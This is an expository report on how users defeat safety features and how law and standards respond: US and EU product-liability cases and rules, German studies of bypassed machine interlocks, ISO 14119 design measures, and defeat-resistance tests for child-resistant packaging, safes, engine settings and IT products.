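The post-hole digger in *Hoover* belonged to Peter Smith, a grape farmer who drilled between 1,000 and 2,000 holes a year with it. The plastic shield sometimes hit the ground and broke loose, and he refastened it with larger and larger washers. After about four years it would no longer stay on, so he threw it away. A new one cost $40 and took at most half an hour to fit, but he didn't replace it because he thought it would break again. In 2004 he lent the digger to a friend, whose 16-year-old stepdaughter, Jessica Bowers, held the gearbox steady while he drilled. Her jacket caught on the exposed nut, and the machine tore off her right arm.

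The jury awarded Bowers $8.8 million. It put 35% of the liability on the distributor, 30% on the manufacturer and 30% on Smith, and divided the rest between her stepfather and the dealer. The distributor and the dealer appealed, citing *Robinson*, but lost six to one. The majority reasoned that the shield had already stopped protecting anyone when Smith removed it, so he had not bypassed a working guard, and that a jury could find that a better shield would have lasted. An engineer for the manufacturer admitted that the shield had occasionally touched the ground in field trials, but nobody had tested how much contact it could withstand.

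The New York Court of Appeals was careful to keep the older rule that foreseeability is irrelevant when someone disables a sound safety feature. But foreseeability is relevant when rough use, such as drilling so deep that the shield hits the ground, wears out a badly designed one. The court also noted an older exception for products that the maker purposely built to run without their safety feature. A driver monitor that the owner can switch off in a menu might fall under that exception.

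Judge Smith, dissenting, replied that the digger, like Robinson's machine, was safe when sold, because the accident could not have happened with the guard in place. He also argued that every successful design claim involves a negligent design, so a rule that protects only careful makers protects nobody. His second point is hard to answer fully, but the cases differ in one practical respect. The gate on Robinson's machine would have kept working if everyone had left it alone, whereas the digger's shield broke under ordinary farm work.

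None of the three people in these cases had removed the guard that would have protected them. New York's rule is therefore harsher than it sounds. It bars claims against the maker by a reckless owner, which few would object to, but also by a teenager whom the owner put in front of the machine.

A carmaker whose steering-wheel sensor can be defeated by a weight would rely on the statement in *Robinson* that a maker need not design a product "whose safety features may not be circumvented". An injured pedestrian's lawyer would cite *Hoover* to reply that a sensor that can be defeated by any steady pull was inadequate when the car was sold. The lawyer could add that the weight doesn't alter the car, so hanging it on the wheel is misuse, and foreseeability matters in misuse cases. This second argument is weaker because the *Robinson* court, in 1980, referred to "consciously bypassing" safety features,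 which describes the use of the weight quite well.

### The Restatement and Michigan

The Restatement (Third) doesn't distinguish sharply between misuse and alteration, as New York does. Its comments accept that a maker can be liable for "foreseeable product misuse, alteration, and modification", as In Compliance Magazine reports. A designer therefore has to consider both the buyer who will lean on the gate and the one who will cut a hole in it. Misuse bears on whether the product was defective and on what caused the injury, but it is not a separate ground for a claim. Fischer (1979) made a similar point about Missouri law, where misuse usually mattered because it showed there was no defect.

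Michigan law differs from New York law. In his dissent, Fuchsberg relied on *Fredericks v. General Motors*, in which a Michigan court held that a manufacturer could be liable for supplying a die set to a small tool shop if it had reason to know that the shop would use it unsafely. Michigan's legislature has since provided that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from an alteration unless the alteration was reasonably foreseeable. Under that rule, Reed-Prentice would have lost its best defence, but Robinson would still have had to prove that the gate was defective. His main evidence would have been the $200 buttons.

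### The European wording

The EU's Machinery Regulation governs what a maker must do before selling a machine, while separate rules cover compensating people afterwards. The regulation defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use not intended in the instructions "but which may result from readily predictable human behaviour". This definition does not depend on how careless or blameworthy the behaviour is. ISO 12100, the international standard on risk assessment for machinery, uses the term in much the same sense, and the term also appears in the EU's AI Act.

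The maker must include such misuse in its risk assessment and design the machine "to prevent abnormal use if such use would engender a risk". Guards and protective devices must also "not be easy to by-pass or render non-operational". The European Union thus requires guards to resist circumvention, but doesn't require them to be impossible to defeat. The state of the art may make some of the regulation's objectives unattainable, in which case the maker must get as close to them as possible. Reed-Prentice would have struggled to call the hole in the gate unpredictable, though it could have argued that sawing through a Plexiglas window isn't easy.

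According to *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, from the compliance site CECheck, the regulation replaces the Machinery Directive for products placed on the market from 20 January 2027. It does not cover cars, which have their own rules.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, governs compensation. It covers products that come onto the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and for the first time it expressly counts software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer expectations test, but it uses the expectations of the public at large, so one driver's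 knowledge that a weight will fool the sensor does not lower the standard for everyone else.

The European Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, would have required courts to consider "the reasonably foreseeable use and misuse of the product". The adopted article mentions only "reasonably foreseeable use". Misuse is still mentioned in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that guide courts but don't bind them. In the text the Council of the European Union published before the final version, recital 31 extends foreseeable use to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator losing concentration or the behaviour of children. Recital 46, which concerns obvious malfunctions, refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour".

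An inattentive driver who nudges the wheel to silence an alarm probably falls within recital 31. Hanging a weight on the wheel and watching a film is also predictable, but it is hard to call reasonable and is illegal in many countries. The Machinery Regulation's definition doesn't require misuse to be reasonable, so a designer may have to plan for conduct that a court would disregard in a claim for damages. This difference matters less for machinery than it might seem, because the directive presumes a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A guard that is too easy to bypass could trigger that presumption.

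Several other provisions matter when a user defeats a safety feature:

- If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. The rule would fit a driver monitor sold as a component better than it fits a whole car.
- Once a defect has helped cause the damage, someone else's act does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim. The victim's own fault can reduce it, even to nothing. A pedestrian could therefore recover in full although the driver had fooled the monitor, while the driver might get nothing.
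- A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a missing safety update that was within its control.

The last of these departs furthest from *Robinson*, where the maker's duty ended when the machine left its hands. If a cheap trick for defeating a car's monitoring software becomes popular after the sale, a carmaker that still controls the software can't defend itself simply by proving that nobody used the trick when it sold the car. But releasing a better version does not by itself make the old one defective.

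### What a countermeasure is worth

Neither the American nor the European rules fix how much a maker must spend on resisting circumvention. The court in *Robinson* described the choice as balancing the likelihood of harm against the burden of preventing it, and one can write that balance as a formula. Let *a* be the share of users who try to defeat the feature, *s0* their success rate now, *s1* their success rate after the maker adds a countermeasure, and *h* the expected harm from each success. The expected harm per unit is *a* × *s0* × *h* before the change and *a* × *s1* × *h* afterwards. The countermeasure is worth adding if its cost per unit, *c*, is less than the difference:

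c < a × (s0 − s1) × h

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 2% of drivers try to fool a wheel sensor at some point in the car's life and 90% of them succeed. A cabin camera would cut the success rate to 30%. Each driver who succeeds has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash that an attentive driver would have avoided, and such a crash costs $2 million on average, so the expected harm per success, *h*, is $2,000. The camera is worth 0.02 × 0.6 × $2,000, or $24 per car. A maker should add it if it costs $15 per car, but not if it costs $40.

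The same numbers show why the law can require a warning even where it doesn't require a redesign. Without a camera, the expected harm is 0.02 × 0.9 × $2,000, or $36 per car. A label that costs 50 cents pays for itself if it prevents 1.4% of that harm. Bowbeer and Killoran would object that this understates the burden of labels, because decisions like *Liriano* encourage makers to add more and more warnings about obvious hazards.

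*Robinson* also disregards how much the share *a* matters. Reed-Prentice knew that this buyer would cut the gate, so *a* and *s0* were both close to 1. If the $200 buttons would have reduced the success rate to 10%, they were worth adding as long as the expected harm from a machine with a cut gate was more than about $222. For an injury costing $100,000, that is a 1 in 450 chance of injury over the machine's life. If only one buyer in 100 cuts the gate and the maker can't tell which, the threshold rises to about $22,000, or a chance of more than 1 in 5. A court could therefore reasonably require the buttons on this machine without requiring them on every machine.

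The formula is accurate only if the countermeasure changes nothing except the success rate. The countermeasure might also discourage people from trying, which would make it more valuable, but it could push the most determined users towards a more dangerous method. If the drivers who still defeat the camera use a method that doubles their expected harm to $4,000, the benefit per car falls from $24 to $12, and the $15 camera is no longer worth adding.

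Harm to anyone counts equally in the formula, because *h* includes everyone. Who is harmed matters, though, if one thinks that drivers who defeat a monitor have accepted the risk to themselves. Suppose $1,500 of the $2,000 falls on those drivers and $500 on other people. Someone who ignores the drivers' share would value the camera at only $6 per car and leave it out. If the whole $2,000 falls on pedestrians and other road users, none of it is discounted and the camera is worth $24. Bystanders did not choose the risk and can't avoid it by behaving better. The market won't reliably protect them either, since buyers have little reason to pay extra for a camera that mainly protects strangers. If the maker doesn't have to compensate bystanders, as *Robinson* might allow, it has no financial reason to spend $15 on the camera.

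Honest users complicate the sum because there are so many of them. In this example they outnumber the others by 49 to 1. If the camera costs each of them *b* in false alarms and irritation, the condition becomes:

c + (1 − a) × b < a × (s0 − s1) × h

With *b* at $10 over the life of the car, the left side is $15 + 0.98 × $10, or $24.80, just above the $24 benefit. An annoyance worth perhaps a dollar a year is enough to reverse the decision. A designer can often do better by reducing *b* than by reducing *s1* further. For instance, the camera system could prompt the driver for a response only when the wheel sensor registers a pull too steady to come from a human hand, a check few honest drivers would ever notice.

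## Machine guards and the motive to defeat them

The design of a safety feature partly determines how many users try to defeat it. If a machine guard hides the work or slows it down, the operator has a reason on every shift to bypass it, which wouldn't exist if the guard were hardly noticeable. Machinery engineers therefore try to remove the motive for defeat through design before they make the guard harder to bypass.

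### How workers bypass an interlock

An interlock connects a guard to the machine's controls. In a common design, a metal tongue on the door slides into a switch on the frame when the door closes. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2013), the second edition of the standard ISO 14119, defines an interlocking guard by three functions. The dangerous parts can't run until the guard is closed. If someone opens the guard while those parts are running, the machine stops. Closing the guard again allows a restart but doesn't cause one. Some guards also stay locked until the danger has passed.

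Because the switch detects only the tongue, a worker can defeat it by inserting a tongue while the door is open. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, studied such methods in German metalworking firms for the country's statutory accident insurers, whose umbrella body is now DGUV. Of the 126 descriptions of bypassing methods they collected, 92 involved these switches. In 40 of those cases, someone had unscrewed the tongue from the door and inserted it in the switch; in 23 they had used another object in place of the tongue, in 21 they had removed the switch, and in 8 they had used a spare tongue. Only 11 of the 126 descriptions involved removing a fixed guard, and 4 involved changing the software.

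A defeat took about 12 minutes on average, and three-quarters of defeats required no special tool or key. Switch makers told the researchers in confidence that they sell far more tongues than switches.

### What the German study counted

This study is the source of the widely repeated finding that about a third of the protective devices on machines are disabled. The figure is an estimate based on 940 questionnaires, about 65% of them from the insurers' inspectors and companies' safety specialists and the rest from other people attending safety courses. On average, respondents estimated that just under 37% of protective devices were defeated permanently or some of the time. The companies' safety specialists estimated just under a third. DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) nevertheless calls the 37% proven.

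The researchers also had detailed questionnaires on 202 machines, which inspectors filled in during factory visits when they found a defeated device or staff told them about one. Because every machine in this sample had a defeated device, the sample can show how and why people defeat guards but not how often. It probably also overrepresents methods that an inspector can see.

Time was the most common reason for defeating a guard. In the general survey, 43% of the reasons concerned saving time, pressure to perform or higher output. On the shop floor, about a quarter of the operators said defeating the guard made the work faster or more productive, and many others wanted a better view of the work. In just over 9% of cases, the work required defeating the guard.

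The inspectors' details suggest that necessity played a larger part than that. Workers had defeated guards on 100 machines for automatic running, and 60 of those machines had no safe way for the operator to intervene by hand. For other modes, such as setup, the figure was 63 of 82. Elsewhere the DGUV report gives the share without a safe method as only 30 to 40%, possibly because that percentage is of the whole sample.

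The operators' explanations need some caution, since the researchers remark that productivity is also a convenient excuse. Operators of machining centres often complained that the guard blocked their view, but the researchers doubted this because coolant and flying chips hide the work even with the door open. People had also defeated the guards on another 40 machines that did have a safe method for automatic running.

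DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a later survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals, conducted between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that workers defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, including 10% where the defeat was permanent. This is not evidence of improvement, because the first study covered devices in metalworking and the later one covered machines in all sectors. In wood and metalworking firms, the new estimate was 39.6% of machines.

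### ISO 14119 step by step

ISO 14119 defines defeat as disabling or bypassing an interlock so that someone uses the machine in a way the designer did not intend or without the necessary protection. Defeat is "reasonably foreseeable" if a person can do it "either manually or by using readily available objects". ISO lists coins, keys, adhesive tape, string, wire and spare actuators (the actuator is the part on the guard, such as the tongue, that operates the switch). The definition also covers removing the switch with ordinary tools such as screwdrivers and pliers.

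This test depends on the means, not on how many people use them. The truck maker in the *Wheels* case could argue that hardly any owner would load a truck to 12,000 lb, but a machine maker can't argue that defeating a guard with a coin falls outside the ISO definition because few people do it. By analogy, a weight on a steering wheel would easily count as a readily available object. A doll's head made to fool a camera is less obvious, but anyone can buy one, just as anyone can buy a spare actuator.

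The designer begins by selecting a device. The 2013 edition has four types, which differ in whether the actuator touches the switch and whether it is coded, meaning that it works only with a particular switch:

- Type 1 is mechanical and uncoded, such as a cam on a hinge.
- Type 2 is mechanical and coded, such as the tongue.
- Type 3 works without contact and is uncoded, such as a sensor that detects any piece of metal.
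- Type 4 works without contact and is coded, such as a radio tag.

The designer also considers dust and other conditions around the machine, and compares how long the machine takes to stop with how long a person takes to reach the danger. If the person could reach it before the machine stops, the guard has to lock.

Next comes the motive. The designer examines each task for a reason to defeat the guard and, if there is one, tries to remove it by changing the design. According to DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021), a maker that can't remove the motive completely must make defeat more difficult. Four measures are common, and they stop different tricks:

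- **Hidden mounting** puts the switch where a worker can't easily reach it, so it is hard to insert anything.
- **Coded actuators** stop a worker from using a spare. ISO calls the coding low if there are up to 9 variations, medium from 10 to 1,000, and high above that. Even high coding doesn't help against a worker who unscrews the door's own actuator.
- **Permanent fixing**, for instance with one-way screws or rivets, keeps that actuator on the door.
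- **Plausibility checks** compare the switch's signal with what the machine is doing. If the operator has just changed a workpiece but the signal shows that the door never opened, the controls can stop the machine.

In the German sample, the most common method of defeat was moving the door's tongue, so fixing the tongue permanently to the door would have been the most direct remedy. But makers dislike permanent fixing because it complicates assembly and maintenance. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, says that switch makers supply single-use screws but machine makers usually don't use them. The 2006 researchers also expected that, as long as the machine couldn't run with its guards working, such measures would change only the method of defeat.

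The third edition of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) gives the motive more prominence. It renames the chapter "Design to minimize defeat possibilities" as "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat", although ISO doesn't list this among its main changes. The listed changes include a fifth type of device, the trapped key, which can typically be removed only when the machine is off and is then used to open the gate. The new edition also adds test procedures and absorbs a separate report on how faults can be hidden when interlocks are wired in series. The annex's method for assessing motive is still guidance rather than a requirement.

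### Assessing the motive for one task

That method comes from IFA, DGUV's research institute for occupational safety, which also offers it as a free web application called *MaSeM*. Someone who knows the machine takes one guard and one task at a time and answers whether the task is permitted in this operating mode and whether the operator can do it without defeating the guard. If either answer is no, the incentive to defeat the guard is "high" and the assessment of that task ends.

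If both answers are yes, the assessor imagines the machine without the guard and rates each possible benefit to the operator as none (0), slight (+) or clear (++). The list of benefits, which the safety equipment maker Pilz (2020) prints on a poster, includes speed, convenience, precision, visibility, less physical effort and fewer interruptions. The incentive is "low" if every rating is 0 and "present" if there is a single plus sign.

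The scheme suits a task mentioned in the 2006 study, polishing a part with emery cloth on a computer-controlled lathe. Setup mode limits the spindle to a speed too low for polishing, so operators polish in automatic mode with the guard defeated. The first two rows of the table describe that lathe, and the other two describe hypothetical redesigns.

| How the operator polishes the part | Permitted in this mode? | Possible without defeat? | Benefit of defeat | Incentive |
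|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand in automatic mode, with the door open | No | Not assessed | Not assessed | High |
| By hand in setup mode, at low speed | Yes | No | Not assessed | High |
| By hand in a new polishing mode, at moderate speed | Yes | Yes | Speed ++, convenience + | Present |
| With a tool inside the lathe, behind the closed door | Yes | Yes | None | Low |

The new polishing mode makes the job possible, but the operator would still finish sooner by defeating the guard. Only the last design removes the motive, because the operator no longer needs to reach in.

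A lathe is used for many other tasks, and the worst result for any task counts for the whole guard. DGUV forbids averaging because a worker who defeats a guard for a rare job may never restore it. The 2006 study supports this rule. In 69% of cases, workers who had defeated a guard for a particular job left it defeated for automatic running, although they could have reversed 90% of the defeats quickly.

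The scheme is also crude because one slight benefit gives the same result as ten clear ones, so "present" covers everything from a mild annoyance to a guard that halves output. It measures only the motive to defeat a guard, so the designer must assess the danger separately. A lathe with no door, for example, would show no incentive to defeat the door, however dangerous the lathe was. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes trials of a related tool that lists 72 possible incentives. Feedback from the trials was that incentives differ enormously between activities, but also that some of those listed were hard to relate to the activity at all.

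### When the fault is in the design

The three results correspond to different views of who is at fault. DGUV regards a machine that gives people a high incentive to defeat its guard as unsafe, and its maker may not give it the CE mark, the declaration that a product meets EU requirements. If the incentive is low and someone defeats the guard, the cause is not poor design. If the incentive is moderate, the scheme identifies a problem but can't predict whether anyone will defeat the guard, which also depends on the people and the company.

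A guard that makes the work impossible gives users a reason to defeat it, so the design can be at fault even when they defeat it deliberately. *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices* (Tomei, 2012) is by an engineer who had at least twice reviewed machines that protective devices had made unusable. The bead maker's moulding machine in *Robinson* would also get a high rating for incentive to defeat the guard when threading beads on a cord, though the New York court did not hold the machine's manufacturer liable.

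The argument is weaker for guards that are only slow or annoying. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) attributes most defeats to deficiencies in the machine's protective concept. DGUV goes further, stating that the likelihood of someone defeating an unsuitable guard is directly proportional to the benefit of defeating it. The 2006 study can't establish that, because its detailed sample contained no machines with intact guards for comparison.

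The later survey offers some indirect support. About 45% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, while 15% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches through a beam. DGUV notes that people generally find light barriers less of a hindrance. But light barriers may also be harder to defeat than a tongue-operated switch, so motive may not explain the whole difference.

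Workers also underestimate the danger. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators in the 2006 study rated the danger of defeating a guard at 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. An operator who sees little danger needs only a small benefit to think defeating the guard is worthwhile. Better training might correct this, but a designer can't count on it.

Some machines have a "process observation" mode, which lets a trained operator watch the work with few protections in place. The mode authorises operators to override safeguards they would otherwise be forbidden to defeat. The researchers found that operators often misused it, so they recommended it only where nothing else would work.

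The scheme separates two motives for defeating a driver monitor. An attentive driver has little reason to defeat it unless false alarms keep interrupting, and the carmaker can remove that motive by reducing the false alarms. Seat-belt interlocks on American cars in 1974 likewise annoyed people who had no wish to do anything dangerous. A driver who wants to watch a film has a motive that no carmaker can remove while the car still needs an attentive driver, so the carmaker can only make the monitor harder to defeat.

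### Employers who tolerate it

A machine maker can reply that a bad guard doesn't stay defeated for months unless the employer allows it. In the 2006 study, companies tolerated the defeat in almost 60% of the cases examined, and in 14% they expected it of the operator. In the later survey, 50.7% of respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard, and only 16.9% could rule it out.

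Where managers tolerated the defeat of safeguards, respondents estimated that workers defeated them on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. DGUV gives an accident rate of 36.8% where managers tolerated the practice and 17.9% where they didn't. It takes these differences as evidence of managers' influence, which is plausible, but the need to defeat guards could also lead managers to tolerate the practice. A manager whose machines can't run with their guards working has little choice except to tolerate defeat or stop production.

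Manufacturers sometimes share the responsibility. About a fifth of the respondents had seen a manufacturer's employees defeat safeguards while installing or servicing a machine. Some reported that fitters had explained how to do it, or that the machine had arrived with substitute actuators.

German rules give the maker and the employer separate duties, so neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other. The maker must provide guards that are hard to bypass and don't obstruct the work unnecessarily, as well as safe modes for setup, maintenance and fault-finding. DGUV treats a missing setup mode as a design fault for which the maker is responsible. The EU's Machinery Regulation also partly addresses the motive to bypass guards. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, it requires that guards "cause minimum obstruction to the view of the production process".

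The employer must assess the risks before buying a machine, involve the people who will work on it, and restore any guard that someone has defeated. Workers must use the guards properly and report faults they can't fix. If a guard merely slows production and someone bypasses it, whoever bypassed it or ordered the bypass is responsible first, but the maker can also be liable for an unsuitable design, especially if the misuse was foreseeable.

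Tolerating the defeat of a safety device can be a crime. An apprentice died at a glass-grinding machine after someone had removed its light barrier. A court sentenced the company's management to imprisonment and a fine for grossly negligent homicide because they had tolerated the removal. Maintenance and production staff also received fines.

The division of duties works only if the maker and the buyer share what they know. DGUV expects the maker to find out which tasks the buyer has in mind or to specify the tasks itself. After the sale, the maker must monitor how customers use the machine. But DGUV finds that, as long as nobody gets hurt, companies often tolerate a defeated guard without complaining to the maker, who then sees no reason to improve the next model.

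## Tests that measure how hard a device is to defeat

A maker can test a sample before sale to find out how easily people defeat a guard, even if it never hears about guards defeated in use. A regulator or standards body decides in advance who the attacker is, which tools and how much time the attacker gets, and what result counts as a pass. A medicine bottle, for example, passes if it keeps enough children out for ten minutes, so nobody has to argue about whether the user behaved badly or the maker should have foreseen the misuse.

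Laboratories measure how hard it is to defeat products such as driver monitors, tamper-resistant medicines and alcohol interlocks. The testers range from four-year-old children to teams with cutting torches, and the pass marks also vary widely.

### Two hundred children and a bottle

American law requires child-resistant packaging for medicines and many poisonous household products. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015) uses panels of 50 children aged 42 to 51 months. A tester takes two children at a time to a quiet, familiar room, gives each the same kind of package and says, "Please try to open this for me." The children have five minutes, during which they may talk, watch each other, and bang or pry at the package. The tester encourages a child who gives up, but may not offer a reward or present the test as a game or a race.

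If either child has not opened the package after five minutes, the tester opens another package in front of them at normal speed, without explaining how. The tester also tells any child who hasn't used their teeth that they may. The children then get another five minutes. The demonstration makes the test more realistic, since children often watch adults open bottles at home.

Any child who gets into the package counts as a test failure. For doses sealed separately, as in a blister pack, a child counts as a failure only after getting to more than eight doses or enough to seriously harm a 25 lb child, whichever number is lower.

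A package can pass even though some children open it. At least 85% of the children must fail to open it in the first five minutes, and at least 80% over the full ten, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*. For this reason Packaging World, a trade magazine, advises against calling such packages child-proof. The number of openings that decides the result depends on how many children have taken part so far:

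| Children tested | Pass: openings in 5 minutes | Fail: openings in 5 minutes | Pass: openings in 10 minutes | Fail: openings in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | up to 3 | 11 or more | up to 5 | 15 or more |
| 100 | up to 10 | 19 or more | up to 15 | 25 or more |
| 150 | up to 18 | 26 or more | up to 25 | 35 or more |
| 200 | up to 30 | 31 or more | up to 40 | 41 or more |

Suppose 8 of the first 50 children open a package, 5 of them before the demonstration. This result is inconclusive, so the laboratory tests another 50. If 7 of those open it, 4 of them before the demonstration, the package passes as child-resistant with 15 openings among 100 children, 9 of them before the demonstration. A package that needs all four panels of 50 can pass with 40 openings among 200 children, or one in five.

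The limits are stricter for small panels because a bad package can do well by chance with only 50 children. If exactly 20% of all children could open a package, it would have about a 5% chance of meeting the ten-minute limit on the first panel and about a 6% chance of failing it. Otherwise the laboratory would have to continue testing.

A pass mark of 80% makes sense if the package is meant to delay children. An adult has a chance to notice a child who struggles with a cap for ten minutes. For some liquids, the rules also require a container that releases no more than 2 millilitres per squeeze, so that a child who gets the cap off can't quickly swallow much.

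### The same bottle in older hands

If adults can't manage a child-resistant cap, they may leave it off, and it won't protect children. The Commission therefore tests every ordinary design on 100 adults aged 50 to 70, half of them over 59 and 70% of them women. Each adult gets only the package's printed instructions and has five minutes to open and close one package, then one minute to do the same with an identical one. At least 90% must succeed.

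Until 1995 the adults in the test were 18 to 45 years old. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) replaced them with older adults, since many people who take medicines are old. Makers could no longer pass the test with a cap that was merely hard to open.

The adult test is more lenient than the 90% suggests, because it leaves out some of the people who have the most trouble with caps. Adults who can't open the package in the first five minutes have to try two ordinary containers, one with a snap cap and one with a screw cap. Anyone who can't open and close each of them within a minute isn't counted. The panel also excludes people with obvious disabilities from the start.

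### Minutes of contact with a safe

Safe tests use skilled adults as attackers. *Secure storage units* (Department of Standards Malaysia, 2014) reproduces EN 1143-1, the European standard for burglary resistance. In its test, a team first studies the maker's technical documents and may try out methods. It then attacks the safe with the tools and plan it expects to give the lowest score. The team works until it has partial access, meaning a hole about 12.5 cm across, which is big enough for a hand. In a separate attack, it tries for complete access by opening the door or making a hole about 35 cm across.

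The clock runs only while a tool touches the safe, so it stops when the team clears debris or inspects the damage. The timekeeper counts blows from hammers swung with both hands and converts them into minutes.

The laboratory then calculates a resistance value in "resistance units":

V = (t × c) + B

Here *t* is the total contact time in minutes, *c* is the highest coefficient of any tool the team used, and *B* is the sum of the tools' basic values. The coefficient reflects how likely a tool is to attract attention through noise, smoke or fumes. It rises from 5 for the lightest tools to 15 for the heaviest tools allowed on safes, and to 35 for some tools that laboratories may use only on strongrooms. The basic value reflects how hard it is to obtain the tool, carry it to the site and learn to use it.

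An electric hammer of medium power has a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 25. If a team makes a hand-sized hole with it in six minutes, the score is 6 × 10 + 25, or 85 units, ignoring a few more for the chisel. Grade III requires at least 80 units for partial access and 120 for complete access, so this score meets the first requirement. With small, quieter hand tools that have a coefficient of 5 and no basic value, the team would need 17 minutes of contact to reach the same score.

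Even a safe of the highest grade, X, can be broken into. Grade X requires 900 units for partial access, which a team using the heaviest permitted tools reaches in less than an hour of contact. The resistance a safe needs depends on its contents. According to the Malaysian edition, an international bank or a high-end jeweller generally needs grade V, while the grade for other owners is left for them to settle with their insurers.

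American ratings are easier to read because UL (2009), a standards and testing organisation, puts the tools and the minutes in the name of each class. The team attacks a TL-15 or TL-30 safe with tools, a TRTL-30 safe with tools and torches, and a TXTL-60X6 safe with tools, torches and explosives. "X6" means the team may attack the body as well as the door. The minutes are "net working time", which also counts only the time when a tool is in contact with the safe, according to the retailer Safe and Vault Store.

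Contact time makes test results comparable but poorly predicts how long a burglary would take. According to the European standard, real attacks are likely to take considerably longer because burglars have worse tools and working conditions. The standard also states that results depend on the testing team's skill. The team is not allowed to pick the lock or manipulate it without damage, because a separate standard covers locks. The rating also does not cover a burglar who has the combination and can open a grade X safe in seconds.

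### Engine settings that a mechanic can reach

American emissions rules use a test of this kind to determine which engine settings the maker is responsible for. An engine may have a screw or a software setting that changes how much it pollutes. To sell the engine, the maker must show that it meets the emissions limits at every setting within the "practically adjustable" range. If a user can easily get past the stop that limits a screw, the settings beyond the stop count too. The maker must then build a better stop or an engine that also meets the limits at those settings.

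The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to define this loosely. EPA's *Adjustable parameters, requirements* (2011), a rule for off-road engines, exempted a setting if the maker had permanently sealed it or if it was "not normally accessible using ordinary tools". It put no figure on the time or the cost. A newer rule, 40 CFR 1068.50, does so from model year 2027. It appears in eCFR's *General labeling provisions*, a page of the government's online code of regulations. A physical setting counts as practically adjustable if someone can change it within these limits:

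| Engine power | Who makes the change | Tools | Time | Cost of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 kW | Typical user | Ordinary | 15 minutes | $30 |
| 30 to 560 kW | Qualified mechanic | Ordinary | 60 minutes | $60 |
| Above 560 kW | Qualified mechanic | Any available | 60 minutes | No limit |

The costs are in 2020 dollars and exclude labour and tools. For the smallest engines, ordinary tools include screwdrivers, pliers, wrenches and electric drills. For the middle group, they also include any hand tool sold in hardware shops or online.

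Some methods don't count, however quickly they work. The EPA calls them extraordinary measures, and they include removing the cylinder head, making a special tool and drilling through a cap. A setting behind a small plug can therefore still fall outside the range, even though drilling out the plug with an ordinary electric drill may take only a minute. Deciding in advance which methods count makes the test predictable for the maker, but it can exclude methods as easy as this one.

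Using a special tool to get past a stop is an extraordinary measure if the owner has to make the tool, but not if shops or websites sell it. A stop that is adequate when the engine comes out can therefore become inadequate later without any change to the engine. If the EPA learns from engines in use that owners can in fact adjust a setting, it may reconsider the maker's claims when certifying a later model year. It may also buy engines and try to get past the stops itself.

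A software setting counts as adjustable if an experienced mechanic can change it with any available tool, including devices that alter computer code, no matter how long the change takes. A maker can keep a setting out of the adjustable range by protecting it with a password or encryption, but must also prevent the passwords and keys from spreading. If the maker sells software that lets independent mechanics reprogram the engine, every setting the software offers counts as adjustable.

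The rule leaves the separate ban on tampering in force, so an owner who defeats a stop can be breaking the law even if the maker should have built a stronger one. The EPA can judge the stop without first deciding how much the owner is to blame.

These thresholds would be hard for other products to meet. Many of the machine guards in the German study would count as practically adjustable even under the standards for the smallest engines, because workers usually defeated them quickly and without special tools. A driver monitor that can be fooled with a $30 doll's head would also count as practically adjustable.

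### Points for an attack on a computer system

Computer security evaluators can't prescribe one list of tools, because attackers keep inventing methods. They score the effort that each attack demands. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, and the handbook for evaluators, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), calls this effort the "attack potential". It is the sum of the points for five factors:

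| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three 10; four 13; five 15; six 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
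| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

Restricted knowledge is what a developer shares with other companies under a confidentiality agreement, and critical knowledge is what only a few individuals have. Opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many samples the attack uses. It is "easy" if the attack needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten samples. If the attacker can never get enough access, the evaluator treats the attack as impossible in that setting.

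The total falls into one of five bands:

- 0 to 9 points: Basic
- 10 to 13: Enhanced-Basic
- 14 to 19: Moderate
- 20 to 24: High
- 25 or more: Beyond High

A low score means that an attacker needs little to succeed. The developer claims that the product resists attacks up to a certain band, and the product fails if even one attack in that band or a lower one succeeds. For example, a product claimed to resist attackers with High potential fails if an evaluator breaks in with an attack worth 21 points, however many other attacks it withstood.

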